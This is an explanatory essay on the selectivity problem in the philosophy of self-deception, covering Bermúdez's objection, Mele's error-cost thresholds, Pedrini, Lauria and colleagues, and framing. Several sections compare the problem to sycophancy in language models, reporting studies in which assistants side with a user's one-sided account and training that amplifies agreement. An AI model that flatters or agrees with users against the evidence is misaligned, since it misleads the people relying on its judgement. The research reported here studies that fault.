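# The selectivity problem for motivated-bias accounts and the uneven distortions of trained models

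## What is the selectivity problem?

In the philosophy of self-deception, the selectivity problem is the question of why a wish biases belief in some cases but not in others where it is just as strong. People who want something to be true sometimes misread the evidence until they believe it. At other times they want something just as badly and read the evidence correctly. Anyone who explains self-deception by the influence of a wish has to explain this difference. José Luis Bermúdez raised the question in 1997 as an objection to theories that explain self-deception by biased thinking alone, and philosophers have argued about it since.

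Jurjako (2013), in *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*, gives a standard example of self-deception. A mother sits in court while a prosecutor presents evidence that her son committed a murder. The evidence would be more than enough for an unbiased observer to convict him, but she stays convinced that he is innocent. Suppose we add that, in the same week, a doctor tells her she is seriously ill, and she wants this to be false as much as she wants her son to be innocent. She reads the test results and accepts them. A strong wish therefore doesn't seem enough to explain her belief about her son, since an equally strong wish made no difference to her belief about her health.

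Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be uneven in a similar way. For example, an assistant might answer a history question correctly even though the user suggested a wrong answer. But when the same user later tells only one side of a quarrel with a partner and asks who was at fault, the assistant might agree that it was the partner, although it has heard nothing that would justify a verdict.

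This assistant is a composite based on two studies. The half about history comes from Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein's *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested 14 models on factual questions accompanied by users' wrong suggestions. The models abandoned correct answers less often on history than on any of the other eight topics. The half about the quarrel comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of real conversations. It found cases where Claude, Anthropic's own model, agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account. The studies used different models and measures, so the composite can pose the question but doesn't measure any one system.

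AI researchers call the fault in the quarrel case sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when correction or reserve is called for. A broader term, distortion, covers any departure of a model's answer from what its evidence or knowledge supports, whether or not the model believes anything. The mother and the assistant raise the same question because in each case something seems to push towards the unsupported answer all along but only sometimes prevails. For the mother it is a wish, and for the assistant it is some tendency, left by training, to agree with users. We can ask why that tendency affects the answer about the quarrel but not the answer to the history question without supposing that the assistant wants anything.

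### Intention or bias

Philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, including its definition. In the minimal definition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), a self-deceived person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it, because of some motive or emotion, and may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The definition includes "seems" because some philosophers doubt that self-deceivers really hold the belief they profess.

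The main division is over how the belief comes about. Jurjako illustrates it with Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, which works well because both sides can explain it. Carlos has failed his driving test twice, and his instructor has said discouraging things, but he knows the examiner personally and has faith in his own charm. He is aware that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. Yet the thought of failing again is painful, so he has a motive to make himself believe that he will pass.

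On Davidson's reading, Carlos acquires his belief by practical reasoning. He wants to avoid the distress, thinks that believing he will pass would let him avoid it, and so forms an intention to acquire that belief and carries it out. Jurjako compares him to a construction worker who wants concrete, knows that it takes water, cement and sand, and so starts mixing them. Davidson is an intentionalist, meaning he holds that self-deceivers intend to bring it about that they hold the belief. This claim is weaker than it may sound because, as Bermúdez (2017) points out in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, a person can intend to come to believe something without intending to deceive himself.

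On a deflationary account, motivated bias alone explains why Carlos believes he will pass. He badly wants not to fail, and this desire skews how he handles the evidence, so he ends up believing he will pass. He may do many things on purpose along the way, such as dwelling on how well he gets on with the examiner, but he doesn't do them in order to acquire that belief.

If self-deception works like deceiving another person, the self-deceiver must believe the truth, as deceiver, and the falsehood, as victim, at the same time (the static paradox). He must also knowingly trick himself, which should make the trick fail (the dynamic paradox). Many philosophers prefer deflationary accounts because these accounts require neither.

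One intentionalist answer is to spread the deception over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of his own illegal dealings and plants false diary entries, knowing that he will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, he consults the diary and sincerely believes that he was not involved. He never has to believe at the same time that he was involved and that he wasn't. But this case is unusual. Carlos does not forge a diary, and much everyday self-deception seems to happen on the spot, with the unwelcome evidence still in front of the person.

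### Mele's account

The deflationary account that Bermúdez attacked is the one in Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*. Alfred Mele, a philosopher, offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a person, S, to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p, where p stands for any proposition, such as "my son is innocent":

1. The belief that p is false.
2. S treats data that bear on whether p is true, or at least seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
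3. This biased treatment causes S to acquire the belief, and does so by a normal ("nondeviant") route.
4. The data that S has at the time support not-p better than they support p.

The word "nondeviant" rules out cases in which a desire causes a belief by accident. Jurjako imagines the mother going to look for evidence in her son's favour, slipping on a wet floor and hitting her head, and the injury leaves her convinced of his innocence. In a way her desire caused the belief, but she has not deceived herself. Mele does not think that every self-deceiver has to meet condition 4, which concerns the balance of evidence. Someone who gathers evidence in a biased way may end up with evidence that really does favour the false belief, and Mele would still count that person as self-deceived. The four conditions do not include an intention, and they do not require S to have believed the truth first.

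Motivated bias works mainly through biased treatment of data, and Mele describes four forms of it. In negative misinterpretation, a desire leads someone to dismiss evidence that he would otherwise recognise as counting against what he hopes. Don, whose article a journal has just rejected, decides that the referees misunderstood a crucial point; a few weeks later, when he is more impartial, he sees that they were right. In positive misinterpretation, a desire leads someone to read contrary evidence as support. Sid is fond of Roz, and when she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. In selective attention, a desire affects which evidence someone attends to. Ann has evidence that her husband is having an affair, but the thought is unpleasant, and she finds her attention shifting whenever the subject comes up. In selective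 gathering, a desire affects which new evidence someone finds. A historian of philosophy who hopes that Plato shared her own position searches the texts for signs that he did, consults the commentaries most likely to agree, and misses rather obvious passages on the other side.

Mele supports the idea that wishes affect belief like this with a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease linked to cancer in its advanced stages. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the connection less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the gap was much smaller and ran slightly the other way. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine probably looked harder for flaws, or read less carefully, because the article alarmed them. It seems far-fetched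 that they intended to end up unconvinced.

Kunda also found that when the article described only modest hazards, women who were heavy consumers were as convinced as light consumers. Mele explains this by saying that a smaller threat gives less motive for doubt. This is plausible and accounts for one sort of unevenness, where the motive is weaker, but it does not explain the case of the mother in court, whose wish about her illness was as strong as her wish about her son.

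### Bermúdez's objection

To explain how a desire could do all this without an intention, Mele draws on what psychologists call cold biases, which are errors in thinking that need no motive. Vivid information influences belief more than dull information of equal weight. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is known as the availability heuristic. For instance, they may believe that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. People testing a hypothesis also look for confirming evidence more often than for refuting evidence.

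Mele suggests that a desire can trigger these ordinary mechanisms. Wanting a conclusion to be true makes the evidence for it more vivid, and so easier to recall later. A pleasant hypothesis may also be the first to occur to someone, who then looks for confirming evidence, as people usually do. Cold biasing is not intentional, so if motivated biasing works through the same mechanisms, explaining it does not require an intention.

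Bermúdez's commentary, printed in the same journal issue as Mele's article, rejects the analogy because cold biases operate whatever the subject matter. Ease of recall, for example, affects people's estimates whether they are thinking about spelling or anything else. But motivated bias affects what the mother believes about her son and not what she believes about her health. A mechanism that operates on every subject cannot by itself explain a bias that affects only some of them.

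The contrast is slightly overstated, because cold biases also vary with circumstances. Mele returned to the dispute in a 2020 article and cited work by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug on the tendency to look for confirmation. How strongly people show this tendency depends on whether they approach a hypothesis neutrally or from the point of view of someone whose job is to detect cheaters. This weakens the complaint about the analogy, but it doesn't help explain why a particular wish biased a particular belief, which is the main complaint.

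The full argument appears in the 1997 commentary and again in a paper that Bermúdez published in 2000. With its steps numbered, it goes like this:

1. Motivated bias is selective. People who strongly desire that p be true are biased towards believing p in some situations and not in others.
2. So a desire that p be true is not enough to produce a bias towards believing p.
3. An explanation of any instance of self-deception has to say why motivated bias occurred in that particular situation.
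4. A deflationary account has only the desire and the mechanisms of bias to appeal to, and a person can have both without any bias resulting. It therefore fails to explain why the bias occurred.
5. An intention to bring it about that one believes p supplies what is missing, since it is present in the cases where the bias occurs and absent in the others.

Bermúdez concludes that only an intentionalist can solve the problem.

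Bermúdez's view of the missing ingredient changed slightly between the two papers. In 1997 he answered the selectivity problem with a desire to believe that p, as distinct from a desire that p be true. (The mother wants her son to be innocent. She may or may not also want to believe it regardless of his guilt.) He introduced the intention to solve a companion puzzle, which he called the revision problem. Two people believe the same thing, want it to be true equally strongly, and see the same evidence against it. One changes his mind, while the other refuses to accept that it is evidence against the belief at all. Their desires match, so desire can't explain the difference. Bermúdez's answer was that only the stubborn one intends to cause himself to believe. By 2000 he was also using the intention to answer the selectivity problem.

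The puzzle about revision makes the logic easier to see because it holds the motive fixed by stipulation. It also shows that the argument is most open to challenge at step 3, which assumes a good deal. Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, and Mele doesn't deny them. Bermúdez later said the objection is aimed at Mele's second and third conditions, which concern biased treatment and its effects. But those conditions are meant to define what counts as self-deception once the bias has occurred, not to predict when it will occur. In his reply to the commentary, Mele said he had offered no account of what is causally sufficient for a motivationally biased belief, and that whether a desire leads to one depends on other facts about the person and the circumstances.

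That is a fair defence of the definition but a thin answer to the question, because the critic wants to know which facts. Mele later gave a fuller answer, that people need less evidence for a conclusion when being wrong about it would do them little harm. Step 5 faces a different objection, that intentions also form in some cases and not in others, so the intentionalist has a selectivity problem too.

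### How a language model is made

Asking Bermúdez's question about the assistant requires a rough idea of what training does, since any tendency to agree must come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict how each passage continues. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing, and in learning to do so it picks up many facts and the ways people talk to each other.

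A base model isn't yet much of an assistant. In a 2025 post about how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI describes two further steps. The company first fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

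Many of those scores are based on human judgement. Usually, judges compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one, and their choices are the preference data. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these data so that it can stand in for the judges during training and score answers that no judge has seen. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

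Sycophancy can come from the people who judge responses. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the question "which response is better?" forces people to reduce everything they care about to a single choice, and agreement with the user's stated position tends to go along with what they perceive as quality. A reward model fitted to these choices can learn to reward agreement itself. It is less clear how much sycophancy this explains. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which aims to trace the path from comparisons to a biased reward and then to the model's behaviour, describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. Sycophancy sometimes increased after this kind of training, but it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm, or both were responsible.

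Some of the judges can be AI models. When Anthropic set out to make Claude less sycophantic about relationships, it built artificial scenarios based on the ways users push back, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written description of how Claude should behave.

Some deference is present before the later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to public release. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version that had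 gone through the later stages gave up its answers to such objections more often than its base model did.

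## Can unequal costs of error explain why bias is selective?

Mele's fuller answer to Bermúdez is that two wishes can be equally strong even when a mistake about one would do much more harm than a mistake about the other. If the mother in court is wrong about her son, little follows, since the court will decide the case whatever she thinks. If she wrongly believes that she is well, she may go without treatment. If she asks for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, she could therefore deceive herself about her son and still accept the doctor's diagnosis.

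### Thresholds for belief

Mele took this idea from psychologists who study how people test hypotheses in everyday life, namely James Friedrich in a 1993 paper and Trope and Liberman in a 1996 handbook chapter. In their model, which Jurjako presents using Bermúdez's summary, a person has two thresholds for any hypothesis. The acceptance threshold is how much evidence she needs to believe it, and the rejection threshold is how much she needs to dismiss it. The first rises with the cost she expects from believing a falsehood, and the second with the cost she expects from dismissing a truth. Both costs count relative to the effort of finding out more, so she may settle a question early because looking further is too much trouble. The costs are subjective and include the pain of believing something dreadful.

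The following arithmetic comes from standard decision theory, not from Mele, and leaves out the effort of gathering information. Let A be the cost of accepting a hypothesis if it is false, R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and q its probability given the evidence. The expected cost is (1 − q)A for accepting and qR for rejecting, so accepting has the lower expected cost when q is greater than A/(A + R). Suppose the mother equally wants it to be true that her son is innocent and that she is well, so that R is 9 for both hypotheses. If wrongly believing in her son costs her 1, she will accept his innocence when its probability is above 0.1. If wrongly believing that she is well costs her 81, she will accept that she is well only when the probability is above 0.9. Evidence that gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.2 will then lead her to believe the first and reject the second.

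So far the mother has not misread anything. She could know that her son is probably guilty and still act as if he were innocent, which is not self-deception. In the model, the costs of error lead to bias by affecting how people test hypotheses. People examine a hypothesis more rigorously when its acceptance threshold is high, so the mother will look hard for flaws in the prosecutor's case and readily accept anything in her son's favour. Selective attention and Mele's other forms of biased treatment can then distort her view of the evidence.

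Mele gives the example of Gordon, a CIA agent accused of treason. His parents and his colleagues have the same information and all want him to be innocent, but his parents conclude that he is innocent and his colleagues conclude that he is guilty. For his parents, wrongly believing him guilty would be worse than wrongly believing him innocent. The opposite is true for his colleagues, because their lives may depend on whether they can trust him.

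This is a plausible explanation, but Bermúdez could say it answers a different question. As Jurjako notes, Bermúdez wrote that the selectivity problem is not about how two people in similar situations come to believe different things. The Gordon case compares two groups of people, not one person in two situations.

Mele's 1997 article has a case that fits better. It returns to Don, who deceived himself into believing that a journal had wrongly rejected his article. Suppose that before submitting it, Don had a backlog of work and wanted the article to be ready as much as he later wanted the rejection to be a mistake, and that the evidence was about equally mixed both times. Yet he did not persuade himself that the article was ready, and spent another week looking for new objections and tidying his prose. Mele suggests that Don strongly wanted to avoid submitting an unfinished paper, but later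 had at most a weak desire to avoid being wrong about the referees.

One might object that the later mistake is costly too, because an author who thinks the referees were wrong may send the same flawed paper somewhere else. Mele can reply that only the cost Don anticipated matters, and that a man upset by a rejection is probably not thinking about his next submission. That seems right, but anticipated costs are hard for others to check. If we infer what Don anticipated from what he ended up believing, the explanation will fit any belief he forms.

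### The cold-water experiment

Philosophers and psychologists on both sides have discussed an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*. It tested whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even when the actions do nothing to cause it. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the experimenters recruited 38 undergraduates for what they called a study of the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water until it became unbearable, and then exercised. The experimenters next told one group that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told the other group that such people can bear it for less time. Then every student put an arm back in the water.

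Many of them changed how long they lasted to match what they had heard was good news. This makes no sense as a way to get a healthier heart because, as Tversky explained in a 1993 Stanford University News Service release, a good examination result cannot by itself improve anyone's health.

The popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind reports that 29 of the 38 students also denied that the information had influenced them, and that 60% of these deniers believed they had a healthy heart. Another popular account, by Dinámicas Grupales, puts the figure at only 20% among the nine who admitted being influenced. That is about two people, so the comparison is weak evidence. The denials are more impressive, because the experimenters had tried to remove the reasons for lying. The students filled in their questionnaires anonymously, and the person running the second session posed as a secretary who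 knew nothing about the study.

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their result, while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. This reading suits intentionalists because it makes the students look like people who carry out a plan and hide it from themselves. It is close to the view that some part of the self actively manipulates information, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, contrast with the deflationary view.

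Mele replied in 1997 that the hidden belief isn't needed to explain what the students did. He was willing to grant that many of them tried to change their result, but he argued that people can do something for a reason without believing, at any level, that this is why they are doing it. A woman might go to law school because she wants her parents to love her, while believing that she is going simply because she wants to be a lawyer. Similarly, a student's wish for a long and healthy life could lead him to keep his arm in the water and to believe that he wasn't doing so on purpose. That belief would come easily, because most people assume that they can't control how much pain they can take.

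By 2020 Mele thought it unnecessary to suppose that the students made any effort at all. He applied the error-cost model instead. A student who thinks that endurance is a good sign has a motive to set a high threshold for believing that the pain is as bad as it was when he gave up the first time. He therefore takes longer to reach that belief and keeps his arm in the water longer.

Later experiments fit a view somewhere between these readings. *Effort denial in self-deception* describes an experiment in which women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried indicated the opposite. Its explanation is that people are unsure how much they control an action, and divide their belief between controlling it and not controlling it in whatever way suits them. Unlike Quattrone and Tversky's reading, this explanation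 doesn't require a full belief that the person is unaware of.

This doesn't settle the dispute about selectivity, because either an intention or a shifted threshold would lead the students to change their result and deny it. A better test would keep the wish for a healthy heart fixed and vary the cost of being wrong about one's heart. Mele noted that this cost would depend on what the students believed about treating heart disease, and that people who already had signs of heart trouble might respond differently. If the error-cost model is right, someone who thinks early treatment would save his life should be less inclined to produce a comforting result. Such experiments seem scarce. *Self-Deception Beyond Speculation*, a review of the empirical research, lists Mele's account among proposals that researchers have not necessarily tested.

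### Must the biasing be intentional?

In a commentary printed with Mele's 1997 article, the philosopher W. J. Talbott agrees with Mele that self-deceivers don't intend to deceive themselves, but he thinks they do intentionally bias their own thinking. He adds that they may do this without knowing it, since people can be ignorant of their own intentions.

Talbott's first reason comes from decision theory. On his view, a self-deceiver wants to believe p whether or not it is true, whereas someone who wants an accurate belief wants to believe p if and only if it is true. If the self-deceiver can either bias her thinking towards p or leave it alone, biasing it will have the higher expected utility, meaning that its outcomes are better for her on average, weighted by how likely they are. So we should expect her at least to try to bias it.

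These preferences are an extreme case of the error-cost model. In the arithmetic above, a person who prefers a comforting falsehood to an unwelcome truth loses nothing by false acceptance, so her threshold falls to zero and no evidence gives her a reason to stop believing it. The mother in court may be less extreme. If she minds being wrong about her son, though less than she minds thinking him a murderer, enough evidence should change her mind.

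Mele accepts for the sake of argument that self-deceivers have the preferences Talbott describes, but he sees no need to also give them an intention. Someone who strongly wants to know the truth has a motive that can block the bias, while someone who wants the belief whether or not it is true lacks that motive. This difference would then explain why only the second is biased.

He also denies that people typically choose to bias their beliefs. His example is Beth, a 12-year-old whose father died some months ago. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing together because they are pleasant, and she avoids thinking about the many times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers because those memories hurt. She does both on purpose, and as a result she comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her most. Her wish to believe this makes the photographs more appealing, but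 we don't have to suppose that she looks at them in order to acquire the belief.

Beth's case is convincing, but it has little bearing on Talbott's second reason, the resourcefulness of self-deceivers. They are especially good at avoiding the conclusion that they hold their belief only because they want to. Talbott mentions the white supremacist Freemen, who defended their doctrines by quoting selectively, reinterpreting contrary evidence and using intimidation. He finds it hard to believe that "blind" mechanisms produce all of this.

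A defender of Mele could answer that "I believe this only because I want to" is itself an unwelcome hypothesis. The believer would have to give up a belief she values to accept it, so she tests it as harshly as other unwelcome claims. This explains why self-deceivers resist the conclusion, though perhaps not how skilfully they do so. Talbott admitted that a decisive experiment on whether the biasing is intentional was still a long way off.

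### Bermúdez's rejoinder

Bermúdez replied to the error-cost account in his 2000 paper. He wrote that for many hypotheses, his motives give him a low acceptance threshold and a high rejection threshold, and the evidence is marginal enough to make self-deception possible. Yet he deceives himself into believing only a small proportion of them, and he asked, "Why those and not others?"

Suppose a man would like to think that his old classmates remember him fondly. Being wrong about this would do him no harm, and he has a few friendly messages as evidence. The error-cost model implies that he is likely to deceive himself, but he may well not hold the belief.

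Perhaps the man has never asked himself the question. Thresholds matter only when someone is testing a hypothesis, and most of the pleasant things we could believe about ourselves never come up. The mother in court, by contrast, can't avoid the question of her son's guilt. This reply deals with some of Bermúdez's cases, but probably not all. People sometimes consider flattering hypotheses that would be harmless to accept and decide that the evidence isn't good enough.

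Mele could say that in those cases the threshold must have been higher than it looked. But, as with Don, this can't be refuted unless we can measure the threshold without looking at the resulting belief. Bermúdez's premise has a similar weakness, since he gives no count of the hypotheses he could have deceived himself about, and people can't easily tell by introspection which of their own beliefs are self-deceptive.

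The rejoinder shows that a low threshold and marginal evidence do not always produce self-deception, but it gives no reason to doubt that error costs make a difference. Error costs still explain well why the mother accepts her diagnosis, which was the sort of case that started the argument. They don't explain why, when the wish, the evidence and the costs are the same in two cases, the bias appears in only one. Bermúdez thinks only an intention can explain that. Other philosophers have looked for a different factor to add.

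### Epistemic values

Patrizia Pedrini suggested in 2010 that the missing factor is how much a person values truth, accuracy, completeness and impartiality, which she calls epistemic values. On her account, a person who embodies a value is disposed to act on it, as a generous person is disposed to help strangers. A mother who embodied these values might want her son to be innocent and have a low threshold for believing it, but she would override the wish and examine the evidence. This usefully extends Mele's account by letting thresholds depend on a person's character as well as her desires.

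Weakness of will raises an obvious objection. People often fail to do what they think best, so a mother who sincerely values truth might still be overwhelmed by her wish on the day of the trial. Pedrini answers that such a mother only judges truth to be valuable, and that if she really valued it, she would act on that value when the time came.

Jurjako argues that this misunderstands dispositions. Sugar is soluble, but it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated. Similarly, a person can be disposed to weigh evidence fairly even when a strong desire stops her from doing so. Pedrini could reply that people embody a value only if they never fail to act on it. But hardly anyone meets that standard, so the mother's failure to meet it would not explain why she deceived herself about her son in particular. Jurjako mentions a scientist who is scrupulous in her work but ignores the evidence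 about her private life, so her values seem to be as selective as the bias they were supposed to explain.

Jurjako keeps the idea in a weaker form. Imagine scoring how rationally someone treats evidence in each of N situations, from 0 to 1. Write the score in situation i as ρᵢ. An ideally rational person always scores 1, so an actual person's distance from the ideal is the average of her squared shortfalls:

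d = (1/N) Σ (1 − ρᵢ)²

The greater this distance, the more likely a given desire is to bias her. Jurjako suggests that when d is below about 0.09, desires will presumably have little or no influence.

Jurjako's formula, offered only as a sketch, roughly predicts who is prone to self-deception, but an average is unsuited to explaining selectivity. Suppose the mother is perfectly rational in nineteen situations out of twenty and completely irrational about her son. Her average distance from the ideal is 1/20, or 0.05, which puts her among the people who are hardly affected by their desires. The scores for individual situations do record where she went wrong, but they don't explain why she went wrong there and not elsewhere.

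### Threat, ambiguity and control

Lauria, Preissmann and Clément (2016), in *Self-deception as affective coping*, try to explain why bias is selective by looking at how people respond emotionally to unwelcome evidence. In their example, Mary goes on believing that her husband Sam is faithful after he comes home late with lipstick on his collar. They think that self-deception requires three judgements, which may be quick and automatic. Mary judges that the evidence is ambiguous, since a stranger might have brushed against Sam on the subway. She senses that the truth would badly damage her well-being. She also feels that she can do little or nothing about it.

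Each of these gives a reason a wish may fail to bias belief. If Mary saw Sam kissing his lover, the evidence would no longer be ambiguous. If she cared only a little whether he was faithful, she could bear to find out. And if she thought she could easily fix the problem, she would be more likely to act than to ignore it.

The requirement of ambiguity has some experimental support. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. Lauria and colleagues suggest that the cold-water experiment worked for a similar reason, because the students weren't sure how much pain they could normally take.

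The judgement about control overlaps with Mele's error costs, because a false belief does more harm when it stops a person from doing something useful than when nothing can be done. The mother can get treatment for her illness, but she can't change what her son did. Both accounts therefore predict that she would be more likely to deceive herself about an illness she thought incurable. Lauria and colleagues cite evidence that seriously ill patients often believe they will recover, which fits this prediction but doesn't by itself show that a lack of control is the cause.

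But suppose the boy's father is sitting beside her in court. He loves his son as much as she does, finds the evidence just as ambiguous, dreads the truth as much and is just as helpless, yet he concludes his son is guilty. The three judgements are the same for both parents, so they can't explain the difference. Lauria and colleagues also propose a mechanism in the brain: bodily signals of threat cause the person to neglect distressing evidence, while dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in desire, leads the person to favour welcome evidence. This may well describe what happens in the mother, but it doesn't explain why the same thing didn't happen in the father.

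## Does adding an intention solve the problem?

In the last section's closing example, the mother and father in court have the same wish, evidence and fears, yet only the mother believes that their son is innocent. An intentionalist can say that the mother intended to make herself believe this and the father had no such intention. Critics of this sort of answer object that people often fail to do what they intend, so an intention doesn't guarantee the belief. They also object that if both parents had the same reasons to form the intention, it is unclear why only the mother formed it.

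### Intentions that fail

Mele raised the first objection in 1997 and repeated it in later work. In his reply to Bermúdez, he wrote that neither desires nor intentions always produce what they aim at. Jurjako adds that someone can intend to become a basketball player and never become one, or aim at a bullseye and miss. Similarly, Carlos could set out to convince himself that he will pass his driving test, spend the evening thinking about his friend the examiner, and still go to bed expecting to fail. The intentionalist then has to explain why the attempt works on some evenings and not on others.

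This objection is weaker than it seems, because Bermúdez asked why motivated bias occurs, and bias can occur without producing the belief. A darts player's intention explains why he threw at the board rather than the wall, even if he missed the bullseye. An intention could likewise explain why Carlos spent the evening thinking about the examiner rather than his instructor's warnings.

The intentionalist can also say that an intention produces the belief as long as nothing interferes. Jurjako (2020) allows this reply in *Samoobmana, namjere i pučko-psihološko objašnjenje djelovanja*, a paper in Croatian on self-deception, intentions and the everyday explanation of action. But Bermúdez objected to desires because they are not sufficient for bias. If a cause must be sufficient for an effect to explain it, intentions that can be interfered with can't explain self-deceived beliefs either.

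### Where the intention comes from

Jurjako puts more weight on an objection about how the intention arises. He starts from how we explain ordinary actions. Jennifer went to the store because she wanted candy and believed she could buy some there. She also intended to go, but this intention does not explain why she went. Her desire and belief do, because they explain why she formed the intention.

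Bermúdez's own account of self-deception has the same structure. In his 1997 version, the self-deceiver wants to believe that p, thinks the best way to get that belief is to bias his own thinking, and so intends to bias it. But people often want to believe something, and know roughly how to bring the belief about, without forming that intention. A nervous speaker might know that thinking only about her past successes would make her feel better, yet keep thinking about the talk that went badly. Bermúdez's question therefore applies to intentions too: why does a desire to believe produce an intention in one situation and not in another?

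An intentionalist might reply that the intention is the difference. Suppose a novelist would love to believe that his manuscript is good. In March he has reasons to make himself believe it but does nothing. In April he has the same reasons, but he forms the intention to make himself believe it and rereads only the friendly comments. If nothing else has changed, the intention explains why he deceived himself in April but not in March.

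Jurjako thinks this reply leads to a dilemma, because the intention must have arisen either by chance or through a conscious decision. If it arose by chance, we have no explanation of why the novelist formed it in April. Jurjako adds that this would conflict with our normal assumption that desires and beliefs lead to intentions in fairly regular ways. An intentionalist could soften the claim by saying that the novelist's reasons made the intention likely but not certain. This is reasonable, but a defender of Mele can say the same about a desire and a bias, so the intentionalist no longer has an advantage.

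If the novelist consciously decided to deceive himself, there is a real difference between March and April. People do sometimes make such decisions. Mele describes an unhappy atheist who is convinced he would be better off believing in God, so he attends religious services and spends time with religious people until he believes. But the mother in court makes no such decision, and neither do most of the people whom philosophers of self-deception write about. Mele can accept that the atheist intended to acquire his belief and still deny that ordinary self-deceivers intend to acquire theirs. So an intentionalist who relies on conscious decisions explains the unusual cases but not the ones in dispute.

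### Loyalty as a frame

In a 2017 reply, Bermúdez agrees that chance doesn't solve the problem and that ordinary self-deceivers don't reason their way to an intention, but he thinks Jurjako has left out the possibilities in between. He holds that forming an intention is partly independent of a person's existing beliefs and desires. A person can form one through deliberate choice or through how they see a situation.

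He takes this idea from Aristotle, who compared practical wisdom to a kind of perception. Aristotle explained action by two premises. One is general, such as that all men ought to walk, and the other applies it to the case at hand, such as that I am a man. Someone can hold the general premise for years without acting on it, until he sees that it applies to his situation. Bermúdez calls seeing a situation in a particular way "framing" it. Framing need not be intellectual, since a person may simply notice what the situation resembles, find one feature more striking than another, or have a good or bad feeling about it.

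Bermúdez's example is a husband who is convinced that his wife is faithful despite all the evidence. The husband may well see her late nights in a favourable light, but Bermúdez thinks this is probably a result of the self-deception. The frame that matters is the husband's view of believing in her as an act of trust and loyalty. He wants to be a trusting and loyal person, so he intentionally comes to believe that she is faithful, without ever deciding to deceive himself.

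Bermúdez doesn't apply this idea to the mother in court, but it may fit her case. She may feel that a loyal mother believes in her son, whereas believing that she herself is healthy would not be loyal to anyone. This would explain why she deceived herself about her son and not about her illness, even though she wanted both things equally. It also suggests looking for self-deception in beliefs that people think they owe to others, such as a spouse, a friend, a church or a country. Framing could therefore explain some of the selectivity.

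It is much less clear that the intention is needed. Jurjako points out that seeing a situation in a new way doesn't always produce an intention. His example, which he takes from the philosopher Frederic Schick, comes from George Orwell's writing about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had gone to Spain to fight fascists and had an enemy soldier in his sights, but the man was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell suddenly saw him as a fellow human being and no longer wanted to shoot. The new frame took away his desire to shoot, and it could do so without giving him an intention.

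A husband's frame could also affect his desires directly. If he sees himself as a man who isn't jealous, and likes being one, this could bias his reading of the evidence without any intention to believe anything. In terms of Mele's error costs, suppose that wrongly trusting his wife and wrongly doubting her would each cost him 3. In the simple model from the last section, he would believe that she is faithful only if the probability was above 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5. Now suppose that he sees doubting a faithful wife as a betrayal, which adds 9 to the cost of wrongly doubting her. His threshold falls to 3/(3 + 12), or 0.2, so the frame makes him much easier to convince even though the model doesn't include an intention.

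More importantly, Jurjako argues that frames leave the question open for intentionalists. If the frame comes between the husband's desires and his intention, we can ask why this frame led to an intention when others do not. If it comes earlier, and affects which desires and beliefs are most prominent in his mind, we can ask why those desires and beliefs led to an intention. We can also ask why he adopted the frame at all. A man who wants his wife to be faithful could just as easily think it naive to believe in her, and he may have a motive for preferring the more flattering view.

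Jurjako acknowledges in a footnote that he is partly to blame for the turn the discussion took. He offered only chance and conscious decision as ways intentions can arise, which invited Bermúdez to look for a third. Bermúdez found a plausible one, but it is easier to show how an intention can arise than to show why it arises in some cases and not in others.

### Other things being equal

Jurjako concludes that the selectivity problem sets too high a standard for psychological explanation. We explain why someone went to the shop by saying that she wanted yogurt and knew that the shop sold it. Many people want yogurt and know where to buy it but stay at home, perhaps because they are tired or want something else more. The explanation still holds, because we take it to mean that someone with that desire and knowledge will go to the shop, other things being equal.

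Jurjako would let an intentionalist say that a strong desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, normally produces an intention, and that this is simply how people work. But then a defender of Mele can say that a strong desire normally produces a biased belief, and that when it doesn't, other things were not equal. Bermúdez had denied this in 2000, writing that a desire is not sufficient for bias even if all other things are equal. Jurjako thinks Bermúdez did not adequately support that claim.

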